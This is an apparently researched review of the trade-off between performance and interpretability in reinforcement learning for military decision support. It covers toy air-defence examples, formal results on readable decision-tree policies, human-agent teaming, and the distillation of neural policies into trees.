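# Measuring the trade-off between performance and interpretability in reinforcement learning for military decision support

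## What is traded, and what decision support changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Defence researchers have used it in simulation to plan attacks, fly fighter aircraft and match weapons to targets. In military decision support, the agent only recommends an action, and an officer decides whether to take it. The best-known agents store what they learn in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that people cannot read as reasons for an action. Developers can instead restrict the agent to a form that people can follow, such as a few rules, but this may exclude the best behaviour. Researchers call this possible loss of performance a trade-off between performance and interpretability, and they disagree about how often it occurs.

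### How an agent learns to recommend

In a simple example, an air-defence post has two interceptors and faces three threats, which arrive one after another. Each is equally likely to be a missile or a drone. A missile that gets through does 10 points of damage, a drone does 2, and an interceptor never misses. For each threat, the agent recommends engaging or holding fire.

Before each choice, the agent observes a state, which consists of the type of the threat, the number of interceptors left and the number of threats still to deal with. Its actions are "engage" and "hold". After each action, the simulation returns a reward equal to the negative of the damage. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one pass through all three threats, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

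Chance decides which threats come, so a single episode is a poor measure of a policy. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, gives the usual measure, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is a sequence of states and actions that the policy produces, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The air-defence example sets γ to 1, so J(π) is the average return.

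The problem is hard because actions have later consequences. Firing at a drone saves 2 points now but may leave the post without an interceptor when a missile arrives. The best policy engages every missile while interceptors last, and engages a drone only when the post has at least as many interceptors as threats left, counting the drone. Under this policy, the post suffers an average of 3 points of damage over the eight equally likely sequences of threats, so J(π) = −3. A policy of firing at everything averages −6. The agent starts without any of this knowledge and learns by playing many simulated episodes, shifting towards actions that were followed by higher returns.

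The example has only a handful of states, so a small table could hold the whole policy. Wargames are far larger. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), estimates that a player of one commercial air and naval wargame has ten billion or more choices. At that scale, developers use a neural policy, a neural network that computes an action for any state, including states that did not appear in training.

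### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. In reinforcement learning, the constraint applies to the policy. One common form is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The first question in a tree for the air-defence post could be whether the threat is a missile, in which case the action is to engage. For a drone, the next question would be whether there are enough interceptors for every threat left.

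Hierarchies are more common than trees among methods that learn an understandable policy directly. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 54 works that use such methods. Twenty use a hierarchy, in which an upper level picks a sub-task and a lower level carries it out. Twelve use rules, ten use trees, and the rest use graphs, equations or programs. The count for hierarchies somewhat overstates the work on interpretability, since only 12 of those 20 works aim at it. Researchers first built hierarchies to make agents perform better.

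A post-hoc explanation does not change the policy. The developers train the network first and then explain it, perhaps with a simpler second model or a picture of which inputs mattered. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier survey, notes that such methods usually preserve the original model's accuracy. The same network still chooses every action, so J(π) stays the same, whereas an interpretable policy restricts what the agent can do.

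The drawback of a post-hoc explanation is that it can disagree with the policy. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. Rudin argues that fidelity must be below 100 per cent, because an explanation that always matched the original model would make that model unnecessary. Suppose the air-defence network has learned the best policy, and the explanation is "engage missiles, ignore drones". Across the eight sequences, the network makes 22 decisions with an interceptor available, and the explanation matches 17 of them, a fidelity of 77 per cent. In all five mismatches, the network recommends firing at a drone, which is the recommendation an officer would most want explained.

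In distillation, developers train a simple policy to copy the actions of a neural one. If the copy replaces the neural policy, it is an interpretable policy, and its own return is the relevant measure of performance. The same copy is a post-hoc explanation if the neural policy still determines the actions and the officer merely sees the copy.

One reason to accept the restriction is that the formal objective may not match the real costs of using a system. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretability to this mismatch. The air-defence example has plenty of it, because somebody chose the values 10 and 2 and assumed that interceptors never miss. An officer who reads the tree can see that it lets drones through to save interceptors, and can object that a particular drone is heading for a fuel depot, which the return does not take into account.

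### What it means to be able to read a policy

Interpretability has no agreed measure, but many researchers start from simulatability, which is roughly whether a person could do the model's work by hand. Lipton distinguished between being able to work out one action from one state and being able to understand the whole policy. In a decision tree with ten levels of questions, reaching an action takes ten answers, which is tedious but feasible. The full tree can contain 1,023 questions, however, and few people could understand them as a whole. For this reason, Lipton denied that trees or rules are inherently readable and argued that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

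In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure both senses without human subjects. They use the time a computer needs to produce one action as a proxy for how hard it is for a person to work out that action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read through. They first rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step arithmetic. Without that step, policies of the same kind came out almost equally readable even when their sizes differed greatly, which contradicts earlier studies with people. Neither measure captures whether the questions in a decision tree use terms that an air-defence officer would recognise.

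Which sense of interpretability matters depends on the reader. An officer with seconds to judge one recommendation needs the first, while a reviewer who must approve the system before anyone uses it needs something closer to the second, because a dangerous rule may be in a branch that no exercise has reached.

### The price of interpretability

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, asked what one pays for insisting on an interpretable policy. Write Π for the set of all policies and Π_I for those of the interpretable form. The price is then

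$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J(\pi)$$

The performance lost to interpretability is the best return any policy could get minus the best return any readable policy could get. We can calculate it exactly for the air-defence post, where the readable policies are decision trees with a limited number of tests. Each test checks either the type of threat or whether the interceptors cover all the remaining threats.

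| Questions allowed | Best policy of that form | J(π) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engage everything | −6 | 3 |
| 1 | Engage missiles only | −4.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Engage missiles, and drones when interceptors cover all threats left | −3 | 0 |

The performance lost to interpretability therefore depends on the form of the policy, and a single figure for "interpretability" in general makes little sense. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the trade-off as a curve showing the best achievable performance at each degree of interpretability. The second question in the table also has a large effect on performance, since a tree that could test only the type of threat would stay at −4.25 however large it grew.

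Requiring a readable policy cannot improve the best achievable performance, because every readable policy is also a member of Π. Experiments still find readable policies that beat neural ones because they compare two policies that training happened to find, and either may fall short of the best of its kind. If a network stalls at −5 while the two-question tree reaches −3, the experimenter will report a gain of 2 from interpretability, even though the true loss from requiring readability is zero. Experiments can also overstate the loss. Mansour and colleagues point out that people know strong uninterpretable policies for Go, chess and Atari games and no interpretable match, but that perhaps nobody has found one yet. Settling whether the loss must ever exceed zero requires a proof.

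### An officer between the agent and the outcome

For an autonomous weapon or vehicle, J(π) would capture most of what matters about performance, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. In decision support, a person may follow, change or ignore the agent's recommendation. An evaluation should therefore measure both the agent's return and team performance, meaning the quality of the final decision that the officer and agent reach together.

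*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two ways good advice can be wasted. People may use too little of it, or they may fail to tell correct advice from incorrect. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A neural agent gets 90 of 100 recommendations right. The officer cannot judge them, so he follows 60 more or less at random and decides the other 40 alone with 70 per cent accuracy. The team makes 54 + 28 = 82 correct decisions, fewer than the agent would have made alone. A readable agent gets only 85 right, but the officer can check its rules. He accepts all 85, catches 10 of the 15 errors and decides 7 of those 10 correctly, so the team scores 92. An officer who accepts every recommendation, however, would score 90 with the first agent and 85 with the second, so the readable agent's lower accuracy would reduce the team's score by the same amount. Experiments with people are needed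 to show which of these officers is realistic.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a version of this with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In their model a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone at an extra cost in effort, λ. A rational person whose own accuracy is a will accept when the system's confidence is at least

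$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below it the person ignores the system, so the system's accuracy there does not help the team. Giving up accuracy on those cases can improve team results if the system becomes more accurate on cases where the person uses its advice. On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier trained this way lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the team's measured utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, measured utility fell, although the model's expected utility mostly rose. The study represented the user with an equation and had no human participants. It shows that a less accurate system can give a team better results, but gives little reason to think that giving up accuracy usually helps.

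*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper example, using agents that play whole games of chess. It compares engines built to play alongside weak partners with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. One of the paper's games comes close to decision support, in which the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak partner picks the move. The paper's "tree" agent looks ahead by assuming that moves will be the kind its partner would make. Against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored about 0.5 per cent of the points. When each engine had a weak partner, it scored about 60 per cent. The tree agent's weakness alone does not explain this result, because the team lost its advantage when the researchers replaced the agent with a copy of the weak partner.

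The partner in those games was Maia, a program that imitates amateurs at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site, and real amateurs might respond differently. The tree agent (named for its search through future moves, not for a decision tree) is not readable in Lipton's sense, but it helped Maia by leaving positions that Maia could handle. A policy can therefore be easy to work with even if it is hard to read, and presumably the reverse is also possible.

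Neither J(π) nor a test of how well officers understand the agent can therefore substitute for measuring the final decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) warns that asking people to guess a model's output can lead to the wrong conclusion about which explanation helps a team most. Its standard is complementary performance, where the team does better than either the person or the system alone, so a trial needs to score all three.

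### Where the military has tried it

Much of the interest has come from wargaming. Armed forces use wargames to decide on future forces and equipment and to prepare for operations. Goodman and colleagues report that Dstl hoped AI could discover better tactics for existing equipment. In 2020 Boron and Darken set platoons against each other on a ten-by-ten grid to see whether reinforcement learning would confirm the tactical principles of mass and economy of force. In 2021 Goecks and colleagues trained agents to run a brigade-scale attack, first in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II and then in the military simulator OpSim, where they compared the agent with a program that followed doctrinal rules.

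Work of this kind overlaps with course-of-action analysis, in which a staff compares candidate plans before the commander picks one. Zhang and colleagues (2020), for instance, trained an agent to learn when and at what distance to commit a fighter and a jamming aircraft against a surface-to-air missile site. In air combat, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for one-against-one manoeuvring, and Soleyman and Khosla built a framework for fights of up to six aircraft a side. Work on weapon assignment, the subject of the air-defence example, is older. Mouton and colleagues (2011) trained a simulated air-defence operator to assign weapons to enemy aircraft.

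Researchers disagree about how much interpretability matters. Goodman and colleagues call explainability "desirable rather than essential". That is defensible for a wargame that analysts can replay at leisure, but much less so for an officer facing an incoming missile. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the most valuable strategies are those no expert would have thought of, such as move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that experts will not trust such strategies without an explanation in the terms of their own field. They also doubt that a simplified model could preserve a superhuman strategy. If they are right, making an agent interpretable reduces its performance most where it has the most to offer, but their position paper includes no measurements of this.

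Some military agents are restricted for reasons unrelated to readability. Goodman and colleagues describe agents that choose among scripted tactics, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar", instead of giving every detailed order. Scripts speed up learning by orders of magnitude but reduce flexibility somewhat. Faster learning matters because training can be expensive. In the same report, they roughly estimate that a single training run of AlphaZero cost more than $250,000. An officer can also recognise "take cover" at a glance, although the network that picked it remains as opaque as before.

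All the military agents described above learned in simulators, and their results measure the agent's return when it acts without an officer. It is hard to establish from outside how far any armed force has gone beyond research. In 2020, Goodman and colleagues were advising Dstl on what it might build, and Andrulis and colleagues wrote that the transfer of such methods from games to practical use was lacking. Both accounts are now six years old, and a classified system would not appear in journals, so the public studies cannot show what is in service.

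## Formal results on when interpretability costs performance

Defence research helped to spread the belief that readable models perform worse. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a research programme on AI that can explain itself. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between a method's accuracy and its explainability. It ranks deep learning among the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees the other way round. One of the programme's two test areas was reinforcement learning for simulated autonomous systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) included a graph, which they called "notional", that shows performance falling as explainability rises.

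Rudin had already criticized the version of this graph in DARPA's call because it wasn't plotted from data and its axes had no units. She also doubted that a fair experiment could produce it, since producing it would presumably mean comparing a tree-building algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

### The best case for each side

The trade-off is most plausible when the right behaviour is complicated and there is enough data to learn it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, acknowledges that more complex models can be more accurate under those conditions. Reinforcement learning in a simulator often meets these conditions, because the agent can generate as many episodes as the budget allows. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) says that demanding explanations may push developers towards rule-based models even where machine learning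 performs better.

Rudin's evidence comes from working systems. When she helped to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models to find and correct faults in the data improved performance more. She also cites COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

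Rudin explains such cases with the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Many different models can fit a limited dataset about equally well, so this set is often large, and a large set probably includes a simple model. The argument is weaker for an agent trained in a simulator, because running more episodes can reveal differences between policies that looked equally good. It still partly applies because a task can have many policies with exactly the same return, and some may be simpler than others.

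The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and five colleagues deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that accuracy almost always falls when a model must be extremely small. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues report from their work for DARPA's programme that many apparently high-scoring reinforcement learning agents were extremely brittle. A neural policy's score in its training simulator may therefore exaggerate how much performance would be lost in use by choosing a readable policy instead.

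### Two sources of lost return

A trained readable policy can fall short because its form excludes the best behaviour, or because training missed the best policy of that form. Let π* be the best policy of any kind, π*_I the best of the interpretable form, and π̂ the readable policy that training produced. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_I)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*_I) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

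The first bracket is the price of interpretability. The second can be called the training shortfall.

In the earlier example with two interceptors, suppose training produces the rule "engage missiles only", whose return is 1.25 below the best. If the developers allowed the tree only one question, the whole loss is the price of interpretability, and allowing a second question would remove it. If they allowed two, a tree could have matched the best policy, so the whole loss is training shortfall, which a better search would remove.

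Most experiments report only the total performance loss, which combines the loss from restricting a model's form with the loss from failing to find the best model of that form. Rudin notes that a poor result could come from either source when an algorithm does not guarantee the best model. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents an exact search, called OMDT, that can separate the two. (A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of a task, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.) In one test, an agent must cross a slippery four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. OMDT found a tree with two levels of questions and a discounted return of 0.37, and proved that no other tree of that depth does better. None of the loss therefore comes from the search, and any gap between 0.37 and the best unrestricted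 return comes from limiting the tree to two levels.

### A diagonal rule and a tree that cuts straight

The loss in performance can depend on what each question in the model may test. Suppose the right rule for an air-defence crew is to engage any threat that will arrive in less than 60 seconds. Time to arrival is range divided by speed. If the fastest threat flies at 1,000 metres per second, it covers 60 kilometres in 60 seconds. Dividing ranges by 60 kilometres and speeds by 1,000 metres per second puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule becomes "engage if scaled range is less than scaled speed". On a plot of scaled speed against scaled range, the boundary between engaging and holding is the diagonal of a square.

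An ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so its boundaries run parallel to the sides of the square. It has to imitate the diagonal with a staircase. One way is to cut the square into n equal strips by range and to split each strip at the speed where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree then has 2n leaves, the end points that name an action. Each strip contains two small triangles where the tree is wrong, each with an area of 1/(8n²). If all states are equally likely, the tree disagrees with the rule on

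$$2n \times \frac{1}{8n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

of them. That is 25 per cent with 2 leaves, 6.25 per cent with 8 and about 3 per cent with 16.

No other arrangement of horizontal and vertical cuts with 2n leaves has a lower error. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the part of the diagonal inside it spans a width w, the rectangle contains a square of side w that the diagonal cuts in half. A leaf recommends a single action, so it is wrong on at least one half of the square, which has area w²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when all 2n widths are equal, which again gives 1/(4n).

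A single slanted question, "is scaled range less than scaled speed?", makes no errors. An ordinary tree also makes none if its developers supply time to arrival as an input. This supports Rudin's point that simple models do well when their inputs are meaningful. A team that supplied only range and speed could measure a real loss of accuracy and blame it on interpretability, when adding time to arrival, which any air-defence officer already uses, would have removed the loss.

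Adding levels to the tree also reduces the error. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns readable programs for scheduling problems, gives a bound on the error that shrinks exponentially with a program's depth. The bound assumes that every condition shrinks the region it divides by at least a constant factor. Similarly, each extra level in the diagonal example halves the disagreement, but it also doubles the number of leaves, and getting the disagreement below 1 per cent takes more than 50 leaves.

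### From wrong actions to lost return

Disagreement with the best policy lowers the return only where the wrong action is costly. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The return that a policy π loses is then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\max_{a'} Q^*(s_t,a') - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

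The term in round brackets is the loss from one wrong action, and it is zero when the policy chooses the best action. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating this loss to judge how far a simplified policy departs from the original.

The table shows the formula's results for the diagonal rule, treating each threat as a single decision. In one column, every mistake carries a penalty of 10 points. In the other, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the diagonal, from 0 on the line to 10 in the far corners.

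| Leaves | States with the wrong action | Average loss, every mistake costs 10 | Average loss, cost grows with distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 6.25% | 0.63 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.0065 |

With 16 leaves, the loss from the same mistakes is 48 times as large in one case as in the other. The smaller loss is more realistic if the threshold reflects a preference, because firing a second early then makes little difference. The larger loss is more realistic if 60 seconds marks the limit of the interceptor's reach, because a shot fired slightly too early falls short. A 97 per cent match with the best policy could therefore mean excellent or poor performance, depending on how much mistakes near the boundary matter.

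The formula averages over the states that the readable policy itself reaches. In a longer engagement, one wasted interceptor can lead to states where later mistakes do far more damage, and error bounds for copied policies must account for this.

### A class of tasks where the price is zero

Mansour and colleagues proved that a family of maze tasks has decision trees that are both optimal and shallow. Each maze is a grid with d dimensions and k obstacles, which are rectangular boxes with sides parallel to the grid. The agent moves one step at a time along one dimension and tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Every such maze has an optimal tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), where depth is the maximum number of questions needed to choose a move. In two or three dimensions this bound is O(log k), however large the grid.

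The proof first extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and draws more lines through the goal. In two dimensions, these lines divide the maze into rectangles that are each entirely open or entirely blocked. The "corners" are the points where lines cross, and there are at most about 4k² of them.

The central step is to show that some shortest path travels from corner to corner. Inside an open rectangle, the agent can move sideways before moving up without lengthening the path, so any shortest path can be rerouted through a corner without making it longer. This depends on ties between equally good policies, much as Rudin's argument depends on ties between equally accurate models. A maze with infinitely many states then reduces to a finite one made of corners, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can solve.

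The tree built by Mansour and colleagues first locates the agent's rectangle by binary search, with each question halving the number of lines left to check. It then picks the corner of that rectangle with the smallest total distance from the agent to the corner and from the corner to the goal. With ten obstacles in two dimensions, there are up to 21 lines in each direction, so finding the rectangle takes about ten questions and choosing among its four corners takes three more. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two questions.

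Lipton's objection that trees are not inherently readable applies here, because a tree for ten obstacles has to distinguish up to 484 rectangles. The questions are also harder than those in an ordinary tree. A typical one would be whether the distance to one corner plus 37 is less than the distance to another plus 41. An officer can do the sum but has to trust the 37 and the 41, because the shortest-path algorithm computed them beforehand. Mern and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier tree policies, in which each observation passes through several layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. A slanted question about range and speed is readable because it has a familiar meaning, which a weighted sum of twelve sensor readings would usually lack.

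The number of dimensions limits the theorem more severely. A rectangle has four corners, but its ten-dimensional equivalent has 1,024, and the tree may have to compare them all. The bound improves if most coordinates of the starting state are zero. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether shallower trees exist, so the theorem does not show that readable policies must fail in high dimensions.

### Tasks that resist a short policy

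A small change in the form of a policy can take it from losing no performance to failing at the task. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, studied two-dimensional maps divided into regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. The simplest readable policy gives one order per region, such as "go right". This works on a map where the route spirals inwards. On another map, the route must cross the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left, so no policy with one order per region can follow it.

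Shabadi and colleagues replace the single order with a program of subgoals. For each subgoal, the agent follows certain moves until it reaches a given edge. They prove that an optimal program of this kind exists on these maps whenever the target is reachable, and that its size grows only polynomially with the number of regions. Commanders could probably read such a program more easily than a large tree, since it resembles a route with waypoints. The result does not extend easily to three dimensions, where no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable.

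Some tasks have no compact optimal policy in any form. In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, Liberatore (2011) studied tasks whose states consist of true-or-false variables and whose rules fit into a small circuit of logic gates. He proved that for some of these tasks, the smallest circuit that represents an optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the task. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a nested sequence of classes of computational problems, does not collapse. Most theorists believe this assumption is true.

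This result also applies to neural policies, so it is weaker support for the trade-off than it seems. Logic gates can reproduce a neural network of ordinary numerical precision without a great increase in size, so a network of moderate size could not represent the optimal policy either. On such tasks, the price of interpretability is positive because the definition compares readable policies with a perfect one. Liberatore's theorem does not show how a readable policy would compare with the best network that anyone could build.

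A short description of a policy can also be useless to a person. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) shows that a simple environment cannot have a complex optimal sequence of actions, because the sequence can be computed from the environment's rules. In chess, "examine every possible continuation and play the best" is a short policy, but nobody could carry it out. Liberatore's circuits exclude descriptions like this one because a small circuit has to produce its answer in few steps.

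### Why the best readable policy is hard to find

Even when a good readable policy exists, finding it can be extremely slow. Several results show that the search is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) proves this for optimal tree policies, even when the task involves a single decision. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) proves that the search remains NP-hard when the tree's overall shape is fixed.

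Decisions over time add another difficulty. *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018) studies tasks in which the agent waits and then acts once, such as choosing when to fire at an approaching threat. Finding the best tree remains NP-hard even when its shape and questions are fixed and only the choice between "wait" and "act" at each leaf is left. In a tree that sorts cases into categories, this choice is trivial because each leaf takes the most common category among its own cases. But a threat passes through several leaves as it approaches. Whether to wait while it is far away depends on the action the tree assigns when it is near, so the actions cannot be chosen one leaf at a time.

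These results concern the training shortfall, not the price of interpretability, and they describe the worst case. For a tree with ten leaves and two possible actions, there are only 1,024 ways to assign actions to leaves, so a computer can try them all. Rudin reports that one algorithm found the provably best rule list for the Florida reoffending data in under a minute by discarding whole groups of candidates at once. *SPOT* (2025) applies a similar strategy, called branch and bound, to tree policies.

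Larger problems usually require shortcuts, such as the one described in the ventilator study, where developers first find the best unrestricted policy and then fit a tree to it. The tree that matches that policy most often does not necessarily have the highest return, as the two cost columns for the diagonal rule suggest. Shortcuts can still work very well when the underlying rule is simple. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which a table with 2k + 3 entries, for any k, reduces to a tree with one question. A task with a huge number of states therefore does not necessarily need a complicated policy.

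### Using the theorems for a military system

Suppose a staff is planning a transport aircraft's route around ten known missile sites and marks each danger zone as a rectangle on a map. If they want the shortest route along the grid, the maze theorem applies, so a decision tree of modest depth can match the best route exactly. A contractor therefore could not justify an opaque planner by promising shorter routes.

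The theorem assumes fixed obstacles, so it does not apply if the launchers can move. It also does not apply if wind can push the aircraft sideways, because the only chance event Mansour and colleagues allow is a constant probability that the agent stays where it is. That probability makes every route longer in the same proportion, so the best route does not change. An enemy who adapts to the aircraft's route departs even further from their model. No theorem described here quantifies the performance lost to interpretability in a full wargame, and none shows whether an officer would understand the resulting policy or decide better with it.

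The hardness results are more useful for judging a supplier's claims. If a contractor reports that a readable agent performed badly, the cause may be a weak search, and an exact search on a reduced version of the scenario could show whether it was. Rudin proposed that any organisation introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A defence ministry could similarly ask contractors to report the returns that readable policies achieve. It would then know how much performance is lost by using the best readable policy the contractor found, though this loss may be larger than readability requires.

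## Benchmark experiments that copy a neural policy into a readable one

Distillation avoids part of the search problem because developers don't have to find good behaviour and a readable form at the same time. A readable policy, the student, learns to copy a neural policy, the teacher. Researchers have tested this on balancing problems, simulated robots and video games. Students often match their teachers on small tasks but perform much worse on some larger ones. A student can choose the same action as its teacher most of the time and still lose nearly every game.

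### Why a plain copy drifts

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The teacher plays many episodes, the developers record each state and the action the teacher chose, and a standard algorithm fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. But a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one mistake can take the tree into states that its training data do not cover.

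Suppose the teacher flies an aircraft along a safe corridor for 100 steps, and each step outside it loses 1 point. The student takes a wrong turn on 0.1 per cent of steps. If it could correct each mistake immediately, it would lose an average of 0.1 points per flight. But the teacher never left the corridor, so the data contain no example of how to get back. If one wrong turn keeps the student outside for the rest of the flight, the average loss is about 4.9 points.

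Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit for tasks in which a single step costs at most 1. If the student π̂ errs on a share ε of the states that the teacher π* visits, and an episode lasts T steps, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

In the corridor example, the limit is 10 points. On some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T, so doubling the length of an engagement can quadruple the loss.

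Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher plays the first round, and the developers fit a student to the record. In each later round, the student plays, and the teacher labels every state the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken. These labels show the student how to recover when it strays into states the teacher did not visit. The developers add the labels to the data and fit a new student to everything collected so far. After the last round, they keep the student that did best in validation. Labelling thousands of states would exhaust a human expert, but a network can do it with little computation.

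The limit on the loss then becomes

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any one student of the chosen form could achieve on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher needs three steps to bring the aircraft back, u is about 3, and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the flight. If one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, as when a missile destroys an air-defence post's only radar, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

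### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally serious. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead give each state the weight

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Q* is defined as before, except that the teacher, rather than a perfect policy, chooses the actions after a. V*(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst available action. When the air-defence post from the earlier example has one interceptor and one threat left, holding fire loses 10 points against a missile and 2 against a drone, so the missile state has five times the weight.

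Q-DAgger is DAgger with these weights. VIPER adapts it to decision trees by drawing training examples in proportion to their weights before fitting the tree. If ε_N now stands for the weighted error, the factor u disappears:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

This holds with high probability after enough rounds. Ruinous mistakes still count because the weights reflect how much reward they lose, but a student that chooses correctly in the critical states now has a much better guarantee. The proof needs a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so Bastani and colleagues present VIPER as a heuristic.

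They also constructed a task in which the student with higher fidelity performs worse. The teacher scores T points. A student that always goes left scores zero, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher approaches zero as episodes get longer. A student that always goes right disagrees on a substantial share of steps but scores within 1 point of the teacher.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong with a few numbers in place of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues report that these trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of a given size did about equally well with either method on the original Atari Pong.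 They suggest that the results could differ because they used a different type of tree or because their estimates of Q* were poor.

The teacher's behaviour may be the wrong target, a more basic problem that no weighting scheme fixes. Suppose the teacher flies through a narrow gap between two radar sites, correcting its course constantly. A small tree cannot reproduce the corrections and would do better to fly around both sites, but it cannot learn that detour by copying the teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that when a tree approximates the teacher poorly, the resulting policy performs poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* also found that VIPER's trees fall short of the best return possible for their size. A failed copy is therefore weak evidence that a readable policy must perform much worse on that task, while a copy that matches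 a strong teacher is much better evidence that little performance need be lost.

### Forty thousand copies

In 2025 Kohler and colleagues used all three methods to distil roughly 40,000 students from a public library of trained neural agents. The students belonged to 15 classes: linear policies, ordinary decision trees in five sizes, oblique trees in five sizes, and small neural networks in four sizes. An oblique tree can test combinations of inputs, as in the slanted question about range and speed. For the Atari games, every student received the coordinates of the objects on screen instead of the pixels.

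| Group of tasks | Tasks | Students | Returns of the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft | 8 | about 35,000 | Almost always match the teacher; networks tend to do best |
| Simulated robots | 4 | about 5,000 | Below the teacher on average |
| Atari games | 4 | about 400 | Below the teacher on average; trees tend to do best |

DAgger clearly beat cloning on the control tasks and the robots, as the theory predicts. The Atari games are the closest of the three groups to a wargame, but their results come from only 1 per cent of the students.

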